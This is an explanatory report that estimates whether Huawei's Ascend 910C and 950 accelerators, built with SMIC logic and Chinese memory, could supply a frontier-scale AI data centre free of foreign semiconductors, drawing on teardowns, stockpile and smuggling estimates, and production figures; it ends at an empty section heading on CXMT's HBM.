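# Could Chinese AI Chips Supply a Frontier-Scale Data Centre Without Foreign Components?

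## What a frontier-scale AI data centre contains, and what counts as domestic

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers for training and running artificial intelligence models. Most of the largest are in the United States. They mainly use chips designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon and made by TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. Since 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to the best of these chips and to the equipment for making its own. The Chinese government wants data centres that need no foreign semiconductors. Its main candidate to supply the chips is Huawei, a Shenzhen telecommunications company that sells AI chips under the name Ascend.

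Whether Ascend chips could fill a data centre as big as the biggest American ones depends partly on engineering and partly on how "domestic" and "frontier-scale" are defined. A chip designed in China can be manufactured in Taiwan, and a site large enough to train a leading model can still be a small fraction of the size of the world's largest. Most of the published numbers are outside estimates, and the conventions behind them favour some chips over others.

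### Inside an accelerator

Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for that arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, notes that "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon (a die) or the complete packaged device, which usually holds several dies.

The logic die does calculations on data held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside it. Thousands of fine wires connect the two, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Engineers call this assembly step packaging. A logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more speed put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies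 to eight stacks of HBM.

Logic chips, memory and packaging come from separate industries, and a shortage in any of them limits the number of finished accelerators. China's leading maker of logic chips is SMIC, and the country's main hope for HBM is CXMT, China's largest producer of DRAM, the standard type of working memory.

Manufacturers name each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres; a smaller number means denser transistors. Yield is the share of dies or packages that work. If defects land at random with an average density D, a die of area A has a roughly e^(−AD) chance of having none. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 67% of dies measuring 4 square centimetres would work, but only 45% of dies twice that size. An immature process therefore sharply reduces yield for large accelerator dies. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the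 West on compute*, put SMIC's reported yields at the 7 nm node below 50%, against 90% for TSMC, and warned that yield also depends on the design.

### From one accelerator to a cluster

A cluster is a group of accelerators that work together on one job, and it also needs other hardware. General-purpose processors (CPUs), which have their own DRAM, schedule the work and prepare the data. Flash storage holds the training data and periodic saved copies of the model. Switches and cables carry intermediate results between accelerators, and over longer distances optical modules convert the electrical signals to light and back. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, a Huawei system with 384 Ascend accelerators also contains 192 of the company's Kunpeng CPUs and 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator.

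CPUs, DRAM, flash and switch chips are semiconductors. Optical modules contain semiconductor lasers and signal-processing chips, and power supplies contain power transistors. Chillers, transformers and backup generators are mostly mechanical and electrical equipment, with a few control chips. So a data centre free of foreign semiconductors needs Chinese versions of all these semiconductors as well as Chinese accelerators.

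Analysts measure a data centre's size by its IT power, the electricity available to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI's *Methodology* usually assumes 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt the accelerators draw, with the extra 0.74 watts going to CPUs, memory, networking and similar equipment. Cooling and electrical losses multiply the total by 1.2 at the big cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere. A 1,000-watt accelerator therefore needs 1.74 kilowatts of IT power and between 2.1 and 2.4 kilowatts of site power in total. *Methodology* estimates the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment.

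### Measuring the arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure the total computation in a training run, and FLOP per second measure a chip's speed.

A chip's speed means little unless the number format is also given. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser (an 8-bit format has only 256 possible values, a 4-bit one only 16), but lets the same circuits and memory connection handle more of them each second. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator commonly used as a yardstick, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Neural networks tolerate the rounding surprisingly well. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use FP8, while *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy,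 describes newer models as training in FP4. Nvidia normally quotes speeds that assume the chip can skip multiplications by zero, which doubles the figure, so Epoch AI halves it.

In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of the work, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then tunes the model with worked examples, feedback and practice problems, and inference runs the finished model for users. Pre-training uses thousands of accelerators in lockstep for weeks or months, so it is sensitive to network performance and to the failure of any chip. Inference can run on much smaller groups of accelerators, but it depends heavily on how fast memory can deliver data.

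No cluster spends all its time on useful arithmetic, because chips wait for memory and for one another. Model FLOP utilisation measures the loss:

utilisation = FLOP in the model's own calculations ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds elapsed)

Some of the shortfall arises inside a single chip. Blablová and Rahman cite benchmarks in which H100s reached only 70 to 75% of their FP16 peak on plain matrix multiplication. A training run also loses time to communication, restarts and idling, so its utilisation is lower still.

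### The H100-equivalent

To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's peak speed in the same format. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's leading accelerator in 2025, peaks at about 752 trillion FLOP per second in FP16, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.76 H100e. The Ascend 950DT, which belongs to the generation that began in 2026, peaks at about 1,000 trillion in FP8, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.51 H100e.

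Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, looks a third weaker than the older 910C because the two ratios use different formats. The 910C has no circuits for FP8, which Huawei added with the 950 series. In a training run that relies on FP8, the 910C would have to fall back on FP16, and its 752 trillion operations per second would be worth only 0.38 of an H100. The 950DT would then be a third faster than the 910C.

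Epoch AI's data centre estimates and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* use 8-bit speeds. The survey *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses 16-bit speeds, so its totals do not convert directly to 8-bit figures.

The measure's largest omission is memory. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second between memory and logic, against 3.3 for the H100, so by bandwidth it is worth about 1.2 H100s rather than 0.51, and bandwidth may be the more relevant measure for inference. Epoch AI has a separate index for the inference that AI agents need, with very long inputs held in memory. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that world capacity on that index grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The index is an estimate of performance, and in a check with a real AI model, Nvidia's GB300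 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

The H100e formula also leaves out networks and software. ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, with a core of modern, tightly linked accelerators. The other has some 7 million, mostly old or slow, and cannot train the next generation of models because its chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives. Programmers use Ascend chips through Huawei's CANN software, which is less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to fall short of its H100e figure for that reason. An H100e total for a Chinese cluster therefore likely overstates its capacity for large training runs.

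### Three meanings of "domestic"

The loosest meaning of "domestic" is Chinese-designed, which covers any chip designed by a Chinese company, whoever manufactured it. Chinese-made is stricter and requires the logic dies, memory and packaging all to come from Chinese factories. Made with Chinese tools is the strictest and also requires the machines in those factories to be Chinese.

Huawei designed the 910C, but a teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The chip is domestic only in the sense that a Chinese company designed it. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had trained a model on domestic accelerators even if their logic dies and memory were foreign.

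An Ascend 950DT with logic from SMIC and memory from CXMT would come much closer to being Chinese-made. It would still depend on foreign tools, because SMIC prints its most advanced chips on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI does not expect China to have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. Whether a 950DT counts as domestic also depends on the individual unit, because Epoch AI expects some to carry Chinese memory and others smuggled memory.

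In a data centre without foreign components, every part must be Chinese-made, including the CPUs, storage and network as well as the accelerators. The chipmaking tools must also be Chinese, but this condition matters more for expanding chip production than for supplying any one site, because a factory that already owns ASML machines can keep using them, though it needs spare parts and cannot freely buy more machines.

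Export controls make these distinctions important. In 2020 the US government forbade chip manufacturers that use American technology to produce Huawei's designs without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It added HBM in December 2024, but according to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. The US still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that none had shipped, because US regulators wanted the chips to stay inside China and Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

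### Two meanings of "frontier scale"

A data centre could count as frontier-scale if it matches the largest site in the world. By computing power, that is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images, company filings and visible cooling equipment to estimate that the site has 1,112,000 H100e, 946 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first by power capacity, with 1,037 megawatts, in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, though Epoch AI credits it with only 818,000 H100e.

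These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. Musk's own count for Colossus 2 is higher. 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026) reported his claim that 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 accelerators were in operation, with three further batches of 220,000 due by the end of December 2026. Epoch AI counts each of these chips as about 2.5 H100e, so 550,000 of them would equal roughly 1.4 million H100e, a quarter more than its published figure.

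The size of the largest site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 H100e and 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, at about 130,000 H100e, but its coverage is thinner outside the United States and may be missing larger Chinese sites.

The other, more modest meaning is enough computing power to train a leading model in a few months. Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Musk's company, as the largest known training run in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One H100 running at full speed in FP8 for 90 days performs about 1.5 × 10²² operations, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run of that length needs 65,000 H100e at perfect utilisation. It needs about 186,000 at an assumed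 35% utilisation, and 325,000 at 20%. At 35%, the run would use a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Developers build sites as large as Colossus 2 because they do much more than one training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of late 2025 could complete that many runs in a month, which leaves room for experiments as well as final models. Published figures for training compute cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also judges that GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. A Chinese site of 186,000 H100e could therefore train a leading model and still leave its owner short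 of capacity for running experiments and serving users.

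## The Ascend 910C: a Chinese design with foreign silicon and memory

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 910C accounted for about 70% of the computing power of the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. A leading training run might need 186,000 H100e, which would take about 245,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 490,000 if the run relied on FP8, which the 910C lacks. Huawei made roughly 600,000 of the chips in 2025, enough in number for either case. But most of them probably contain Taiwanese logic dies and nearly all of them contain Korean memory, and Huawei drew both from stocks that it could not easily refill.

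The Ascend 910C is essentially two older 910B chips in one package. The 910B has one logic die of about 665 square millimetres and 64 GB of HBM in four 16 GB stacks. The 910C has two of the same dies and 128 GB in eight stacks. Huawei can therefore use the same dies and memory to make either chip, and analysts can work out how many accelerators a stock of parts would make by dividing it by the number each chip needs.

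### What the teardowns found

TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, takes chips apart to work out who made them and how. In October 2024 it examined a 910B from an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for AI training, Asia Times reported. The logic die came from TSMC, which had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses, which it released only to subscribers. The main public account, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), reported in October that TechInsights had found TSMC logic dies and an older generation of HBM in "multiple samples" of the 910C. Investing.com's summary, *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025), adds that the Samsung memory and the SK Hynix memory came from separate samples.

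These accounts do not give the number of samples or explain how TechInsights obtained them, and Bloomberg limited its claim to "at least some" of Huawei's processors. Two chips are weak evidence about a production run of more than half a million. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, two chips picked at random would both have TSMC dies a quarter of the time.

Other chips provide some further evidence. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had all acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one used TSMC dies. They did not say how many chips this covered. They were writing in April 2025, when SMIC was still increasing its output, so the samples probably lean towards early production.

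TSMC did not dispute the finding. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC told reporters that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent or more advanced product. If that is right, Huawei was using up old stock. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues had mentioned a rumour that new TSMC wafers were still reaching Huawei through another company, but they could not verify it.

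### How the TSMC dies reached Huawei

The US put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019. Huawei could not order from TSMC directly, so the dies appear to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment. Sophgo ordered them from TSMC as its own product.

After the 910B teardown, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it. When the Taipei Times (2024) published the story, Reuters had not been able to determine how the die ended up in a Huawei product.

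By April 2025, Reuters had reported that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (Cao, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, 2025). The US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC, which could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions (TrendForce, *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips*, 2025), so a $1 billion maximum would correspond to $500 million of wafers, about what Patel and colleagues think Huawei bought through Sophgo. The Reuters report described only a possible penalty, although several outlets, including Notebookcheck, later wrote that TSMC had been fined. The Commerce Department also moved to put Sophgo on the Entity List, according to Silicon UK.

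Estimates of how many dies TSMC made differ. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of more than 2.9 million. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Both could be true, since the officials gave only a minimum, but the difference affects how much silicon SMIC must have supplied. SemiAnalysis's total would be enough to make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs if Huawei spoiled no dies in packaging.

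### The memory stockpile

Foreign memory was harder to replace than foreign logic. Even in November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei's output in 2025 therefore depended on HBM that Chinese buyers had imported before the US controls took effect.

The US government announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them between those two dates. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, and its Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to about 13 million stacks.

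SemiAnalysis also described a way for HBM to enter China after the deadline. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's regional distributor, CoAsia, sold HBM to the chip design company Faraday. A packaging firm then mounted the memory beside a cheap 16 nm logic die, and Faraday shipped the result to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory. The ban covered bare HBM stacks but allowed finished chips below a performance limit, so Patel and colleagues considered the shipments technically legal.

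The public evidence for this trade is mostly financial. CoAsia's revenue surged soon after the controls began, which is suggestive, but revenue figures do not show what was sold or who the final buyer was. By September 2025 the companies' revenues had returned to normal, which led Patel and colleagues to believe that the route had closed, though they thought other routes might exist.

Epoch AI used the same revenue figures to estimate how much smuggled HBM Huawei received. It assumed that all of CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above a baseline came from smuggled HBM, that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte, and that Huawei received 80% of it. On these assumptions, Huawei received enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and advises treating it as a scenario. Elsewhere, it gives $10 to $20 per gigabyte as the usual price range for HBM,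 which would put the estimate between about 110,000 and 225,000 chips. If half of the extra revenue came from ordinary business, all of these figures would halve.

### How many Ascends Huawei made

All the published production totals for 2024 and 2025 are outside estimates. Patel and colleagues put output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI based its figures on a comparison of other estimates, including those from the investment research firm Bernstein and a Bloomberg report that relied on anonymous sources.

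| Estimate | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | none given | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | none given | none given | none given | 300,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates closely match SemiAnalysis's but don't independently confirm them. For the 910C in 2025, Epoch AI mostly adopted SemiAnalysis's number because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail than the other sources and specialises in semiconductors. Their 2024 estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI chose the end of the range that matches a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr of about 400,000 910B shipments.

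The estimates disagree most on the 910C in 2025, where the highest is more than twice the lowest. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 comes from a report, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. The report's sources also said that US sanctions had made it hard for Huawei to ship the chip for much of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 653,000, and nobody has published a count that would settle the question.

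Official and early figures were lower still. The Commerce Department put total Ascend production in 2025 at 200,000, and the Financial Times reported 200,000 910Bs for 2024. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman used 200,000 for 2024 and a reported target of 400,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates are double both figures.

Epoch AI estimates the computing power at 180,000 H100e for 2024 and 530,000 (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000) for 2025. These totals favour the 910C because Epoch AI assumes the chip runs 8-bit integer arithmetic at twice its FP16 speed, a specification Huawei has not published.

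### What was left at the end of 2025

Epoch AI combined the stockpile and production estimates to work out how many more 910Cs Huawei could build from its remaining memory. It started with 13 million memory stacks and assumed that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracted the memory used in late 2024 and 2025 for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, assuming that 80% of packages worked and that the memory in the rest was lost.

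At four stacks each, the 910Bs hold 1.2 million stacks, and at eight each the 910Cs hold 4.88 million. Dividing the sum by 0.8 to allow for failed packages gives 7.6 million stacks used, which leaves 2.8 million. These are enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 80%, or 280,000, would work. As a formula:

910Cs left = (stacks bought × Huawei's share × yield − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

Smuggled memory may have supplied 150,000 chips in 2025, which would have left stockpiled memory for the same number unused. Adding these 150,000 chips gives Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 further 910Cs for 2026.

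The 280,000 is a fairly small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions move it a lot:

| Changed assumption | 910Cs left, before smuggling |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's case) | 280,000 |
| Huawei received 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei received all of the stacks | 540,000 |
| 70% of packages worked | 150,000 |
| 90% of packages worked | 410,000 |
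| China bought only the 11.4 million stacks from Samsung | 152,000 |
| Huawei had built 300,000 910Cs, not 610,000 | 590,000 |

Huawei's share of the stockpiled memory is probably the least certain input. Epoch AI chose 80% to match Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power, but Patel and colleagues at first attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei. With less than about 58%, Huawei would have run out of stockpiled memory before completing the 2025 production that Epoch AI assumes.

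There is also some outside evidence for the yield. TrendForce, summarising the CSIS report, gives a figure of about 75% for 910Cs that had completed advanced packaging. If that figure is a yield, it would leave 215,000 chips. SemiAnalysis says 13 million stacks would make 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes no packaging losses. At Epoch AI's 80% yield, they would make 1.3 million.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of this stock in 2026, when it will be making both the 910C and the newer Ascend 950.

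### How much of the logic came from SMIC

SMIC was also making 910-series dies, although TechInsights' published findings on the 910C mention only TSMC's. SemiAnalysis dates the start of SMIC's production ramp to the third quarter of 2024, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. SMIC had already made Huawei's smartphone processors on its 7 nm process, but an Ascend die has about six times the area, which lowered yields.

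No one has published a measurement of SMIC's share, and it cannot be worked out from the production totals. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the Ascends finished in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2.0 million logic dies. If a fifth of packages failed and their dies were lost, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC supplied 2.9 million, which would have covered all of them. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply about half a million, or a fifth of the total.

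Forecasts of SMIC's 2025 output differ widely. The bank J.P. Morgan expected Huawei to receive 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories, about a third of the dies needed for that year's Ascend production. The true share was probably lower, because J.P. Morgan also estimated that SMIC took about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished 910C, too long for many of those dies to be used in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies, with many of them waiting for memory. In the same article, they estimated that Huawei could make only 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 even without a memory shortage, so their higher forecast deserves some caution.

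The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may be another clue, as Epoch AI suggests that it could count only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Those chips would be about a quarter of 2025 production. This interpretation is more plausible for logic than for whole accelerators, because CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025.

SMIC's share affects how many chips Huawei can make in future, but it does little to reduce the existing 910Cs' reliance on foreign components. Chips with SMIC dies also needed HBM, and in Epoch AI's model all of the 910C's memory, including for units built in 2026, comes from the stockpile of foreign memory or from smuggling.

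## The Ascend 950: what Chinese factories can make

Once Huawei has used up its stock of Korean memory, it can build only as many accelerators as Chinese factories and smugglers can supply parts for. Huawei is adapting with the Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026. The chip's logic dies are smaller than the 910C's, so a larger share of them should work, and it comes in two versions, one of which probably needs no HBM. Chinese factories can probably make enough logic dies for it, but in 2026 they could make very little HBM.

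### Smaller dies for a less mature process

The 950's two logic dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, against 665 for the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to raise the yield, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The yield formula e^(−AD) gives the size of the gain. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that SMIC gets a 70% yield on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this density to larger dies on a standard 300 mm wafer, excluding partial dies at the edge.

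| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Whole dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

Each accelerator needs two dies, so a wafer would supply about 25 Ascend 950s but only 7 Ascend 910Cs. A 950 has less computing power than a 910C (0.51 H100e compared with 0.76), but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much in total.

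The 70% is an assumption, and the formula counts every flawed die as waste, although chipmakers can often make one usable by switching off the faulty part. The comparison also assumes that SMIC makes both chips on the same process, which it probably does not.

### How good SMIC's process is

Factories print circuits onto wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. SMIC uses the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine 193 nm light through a thin layer of water. It gets finer features than one exposure allows by building up a single layer of the chip in two or four passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance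 of misalignment.

SMIC calls its versions of this process N+1, N+2 and N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. They measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million on N6, a TSMC process that uses some EUV. N6 is several generations old, and SMIC needs far more multi-patterning to match it. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's next accelerators, at 224 million.

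A process's density does not indicate its yield, and experts have been sceptical about N+3's yield. In March, after TechInsights had torn down the Kirin 9030, its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and too few would work. Epoch AI nevertheless places the 950 on N+3. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published in May, makes the two positions easier to reconcile. It argued that Chinese companies would get reasonable yields and large volumes by joining smaller dies with advanced packaging, which is broadly how the 950 is built. Still, all the physical evidence about N+3 cited here comes from a phone chip, and only a teardown of a 950 could confirm which process SMIC uses for it.

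Published yield estimates cluster around 20%. TrendForce gave that figure for N+3 and its successor N+4 in December 2025, and said N+2 was the most advanced SMIC process with good, stable yields. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the yield of SMIC's 5 nm process at "as low as 20 percent" and its costs 40 to 50% above TSMC's. This process is probably N+3 or something close to it. Blablová and Rahman's earlier figure of below 50% was for 7 nm chips.

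A 20% yield is hard to interpret without the die size. If 20% of 400 mm² dies work, there are 0.40 defects per square centimetre, and 58% of phone-sized dies would work. If only 20% of phone-sized dies work, under 1% of the 950's dies would work, and Huawei could not be making hundreds of thousands of the chips. The 20% figure therefore more plausibly refers to 400 mm² dies, at least by 2026.

### Is logic the bottleneck?

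Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026. If 80% of packages work, that takes about 2.7 million good logic dies. SMIC would need to process about 4,400 wafers a month at a 35% yield, or about 7,800 at 20%. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. At the lower yield, the 950 would take up about an eighth of the capacity forecast for 2026.

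There are reasons for caution. The 60,000 covers N+2 as well as N+3, and other customers want much of it. Fedasiuk and Torres also cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. That is enough for 800,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses, a quarter fewer than Epoch AI's count of 950s. Either Huawei has raised its target or Epoch AI's number is too high.

SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), though the company attributed the surge mostly to supporting chips such as power-management parts. More advanced capacity may come from elsewhere. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei was building its own factories, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract manufacturer, at the government's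 direction.

### Two versions for two kinds of memory

Huawei sells the same pair of logic dies with two different memory systems. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 GB that delivers 4 terabytes per second. Both reach about 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

The versions suit different stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the user's whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one piece at a time and has to reread its parameters and its stored data about the conversation for every piece. Slow memory therefore delays decode much more than prefill. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, while the 950DT suits decode and other work that needs fast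 memory.

Epoch AI argues that the 950PR's memory is probably not HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The memory bandwidth is half that of the 910C, although the capacity is the same. At the start of 2026, CXMT could not have supplied HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it was making plenty of LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. Ahmad and Wagner add some support, since they found CXMT's LPDDR in one version of Huawei's flagship phone, in a package dated November 2025.

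Huawei itself calls the memory HBM. Tom's Hardware quotes Huawei's promise of "two proprietary HBMs" and says the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, has 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed a hybrid for Huawei that fits neither standard. Huawei has not said who makes the memory, which matters more for supply than what it is called.

The 950DT needs real HBM, but the old stockpile is unsuitable. Each of the chip's four memory sites needs a stack of at least 24 GB, and the stockpile is mostly slower 16 GB stacks. Huawei can use those only in the 910C, so it has kept making that chip alongside its successor.

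### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table's last column multiplies each count by the chip's H100e rating.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably CXMT, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile of foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

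These add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of the estimates.

If the 950PR's memory is all Chinese, about two-thirds of these Ascends, with 57% of the computing power, would have both Chinese logic and Chinese memory. Chips with Chinese HBM would provide only 14% of the computing power. The rest of the Chinese-made total would come from 950PRs, whose slow memory suits them poorly to work that moves a lot of data.

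The inputs vary in quality. The 750,000 figure is a shipping plan reported by Tom's Hardware. The 430,000 and 80,000 figures depend on uncertain estimates of stockpiled and smuggled memory. Epoch AI checks the total against a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites a later count by the market research firm IDC, which found that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China from January to June. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship another 928,000 by December, 62% more than in the first half. That is possible, because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter.

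Revenue is another rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives $12 billion for 2026 and $7.5 billion for 2025. Dividing by Epoch AI's unit counts gives about $8,000 per chip in 2026 and $9,400 in 2025. A modest fall makes sense if half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs with cheap memory, so the revenue forecast fits the estimate. It fits less well with the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

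### CXMT's slow start in HBM

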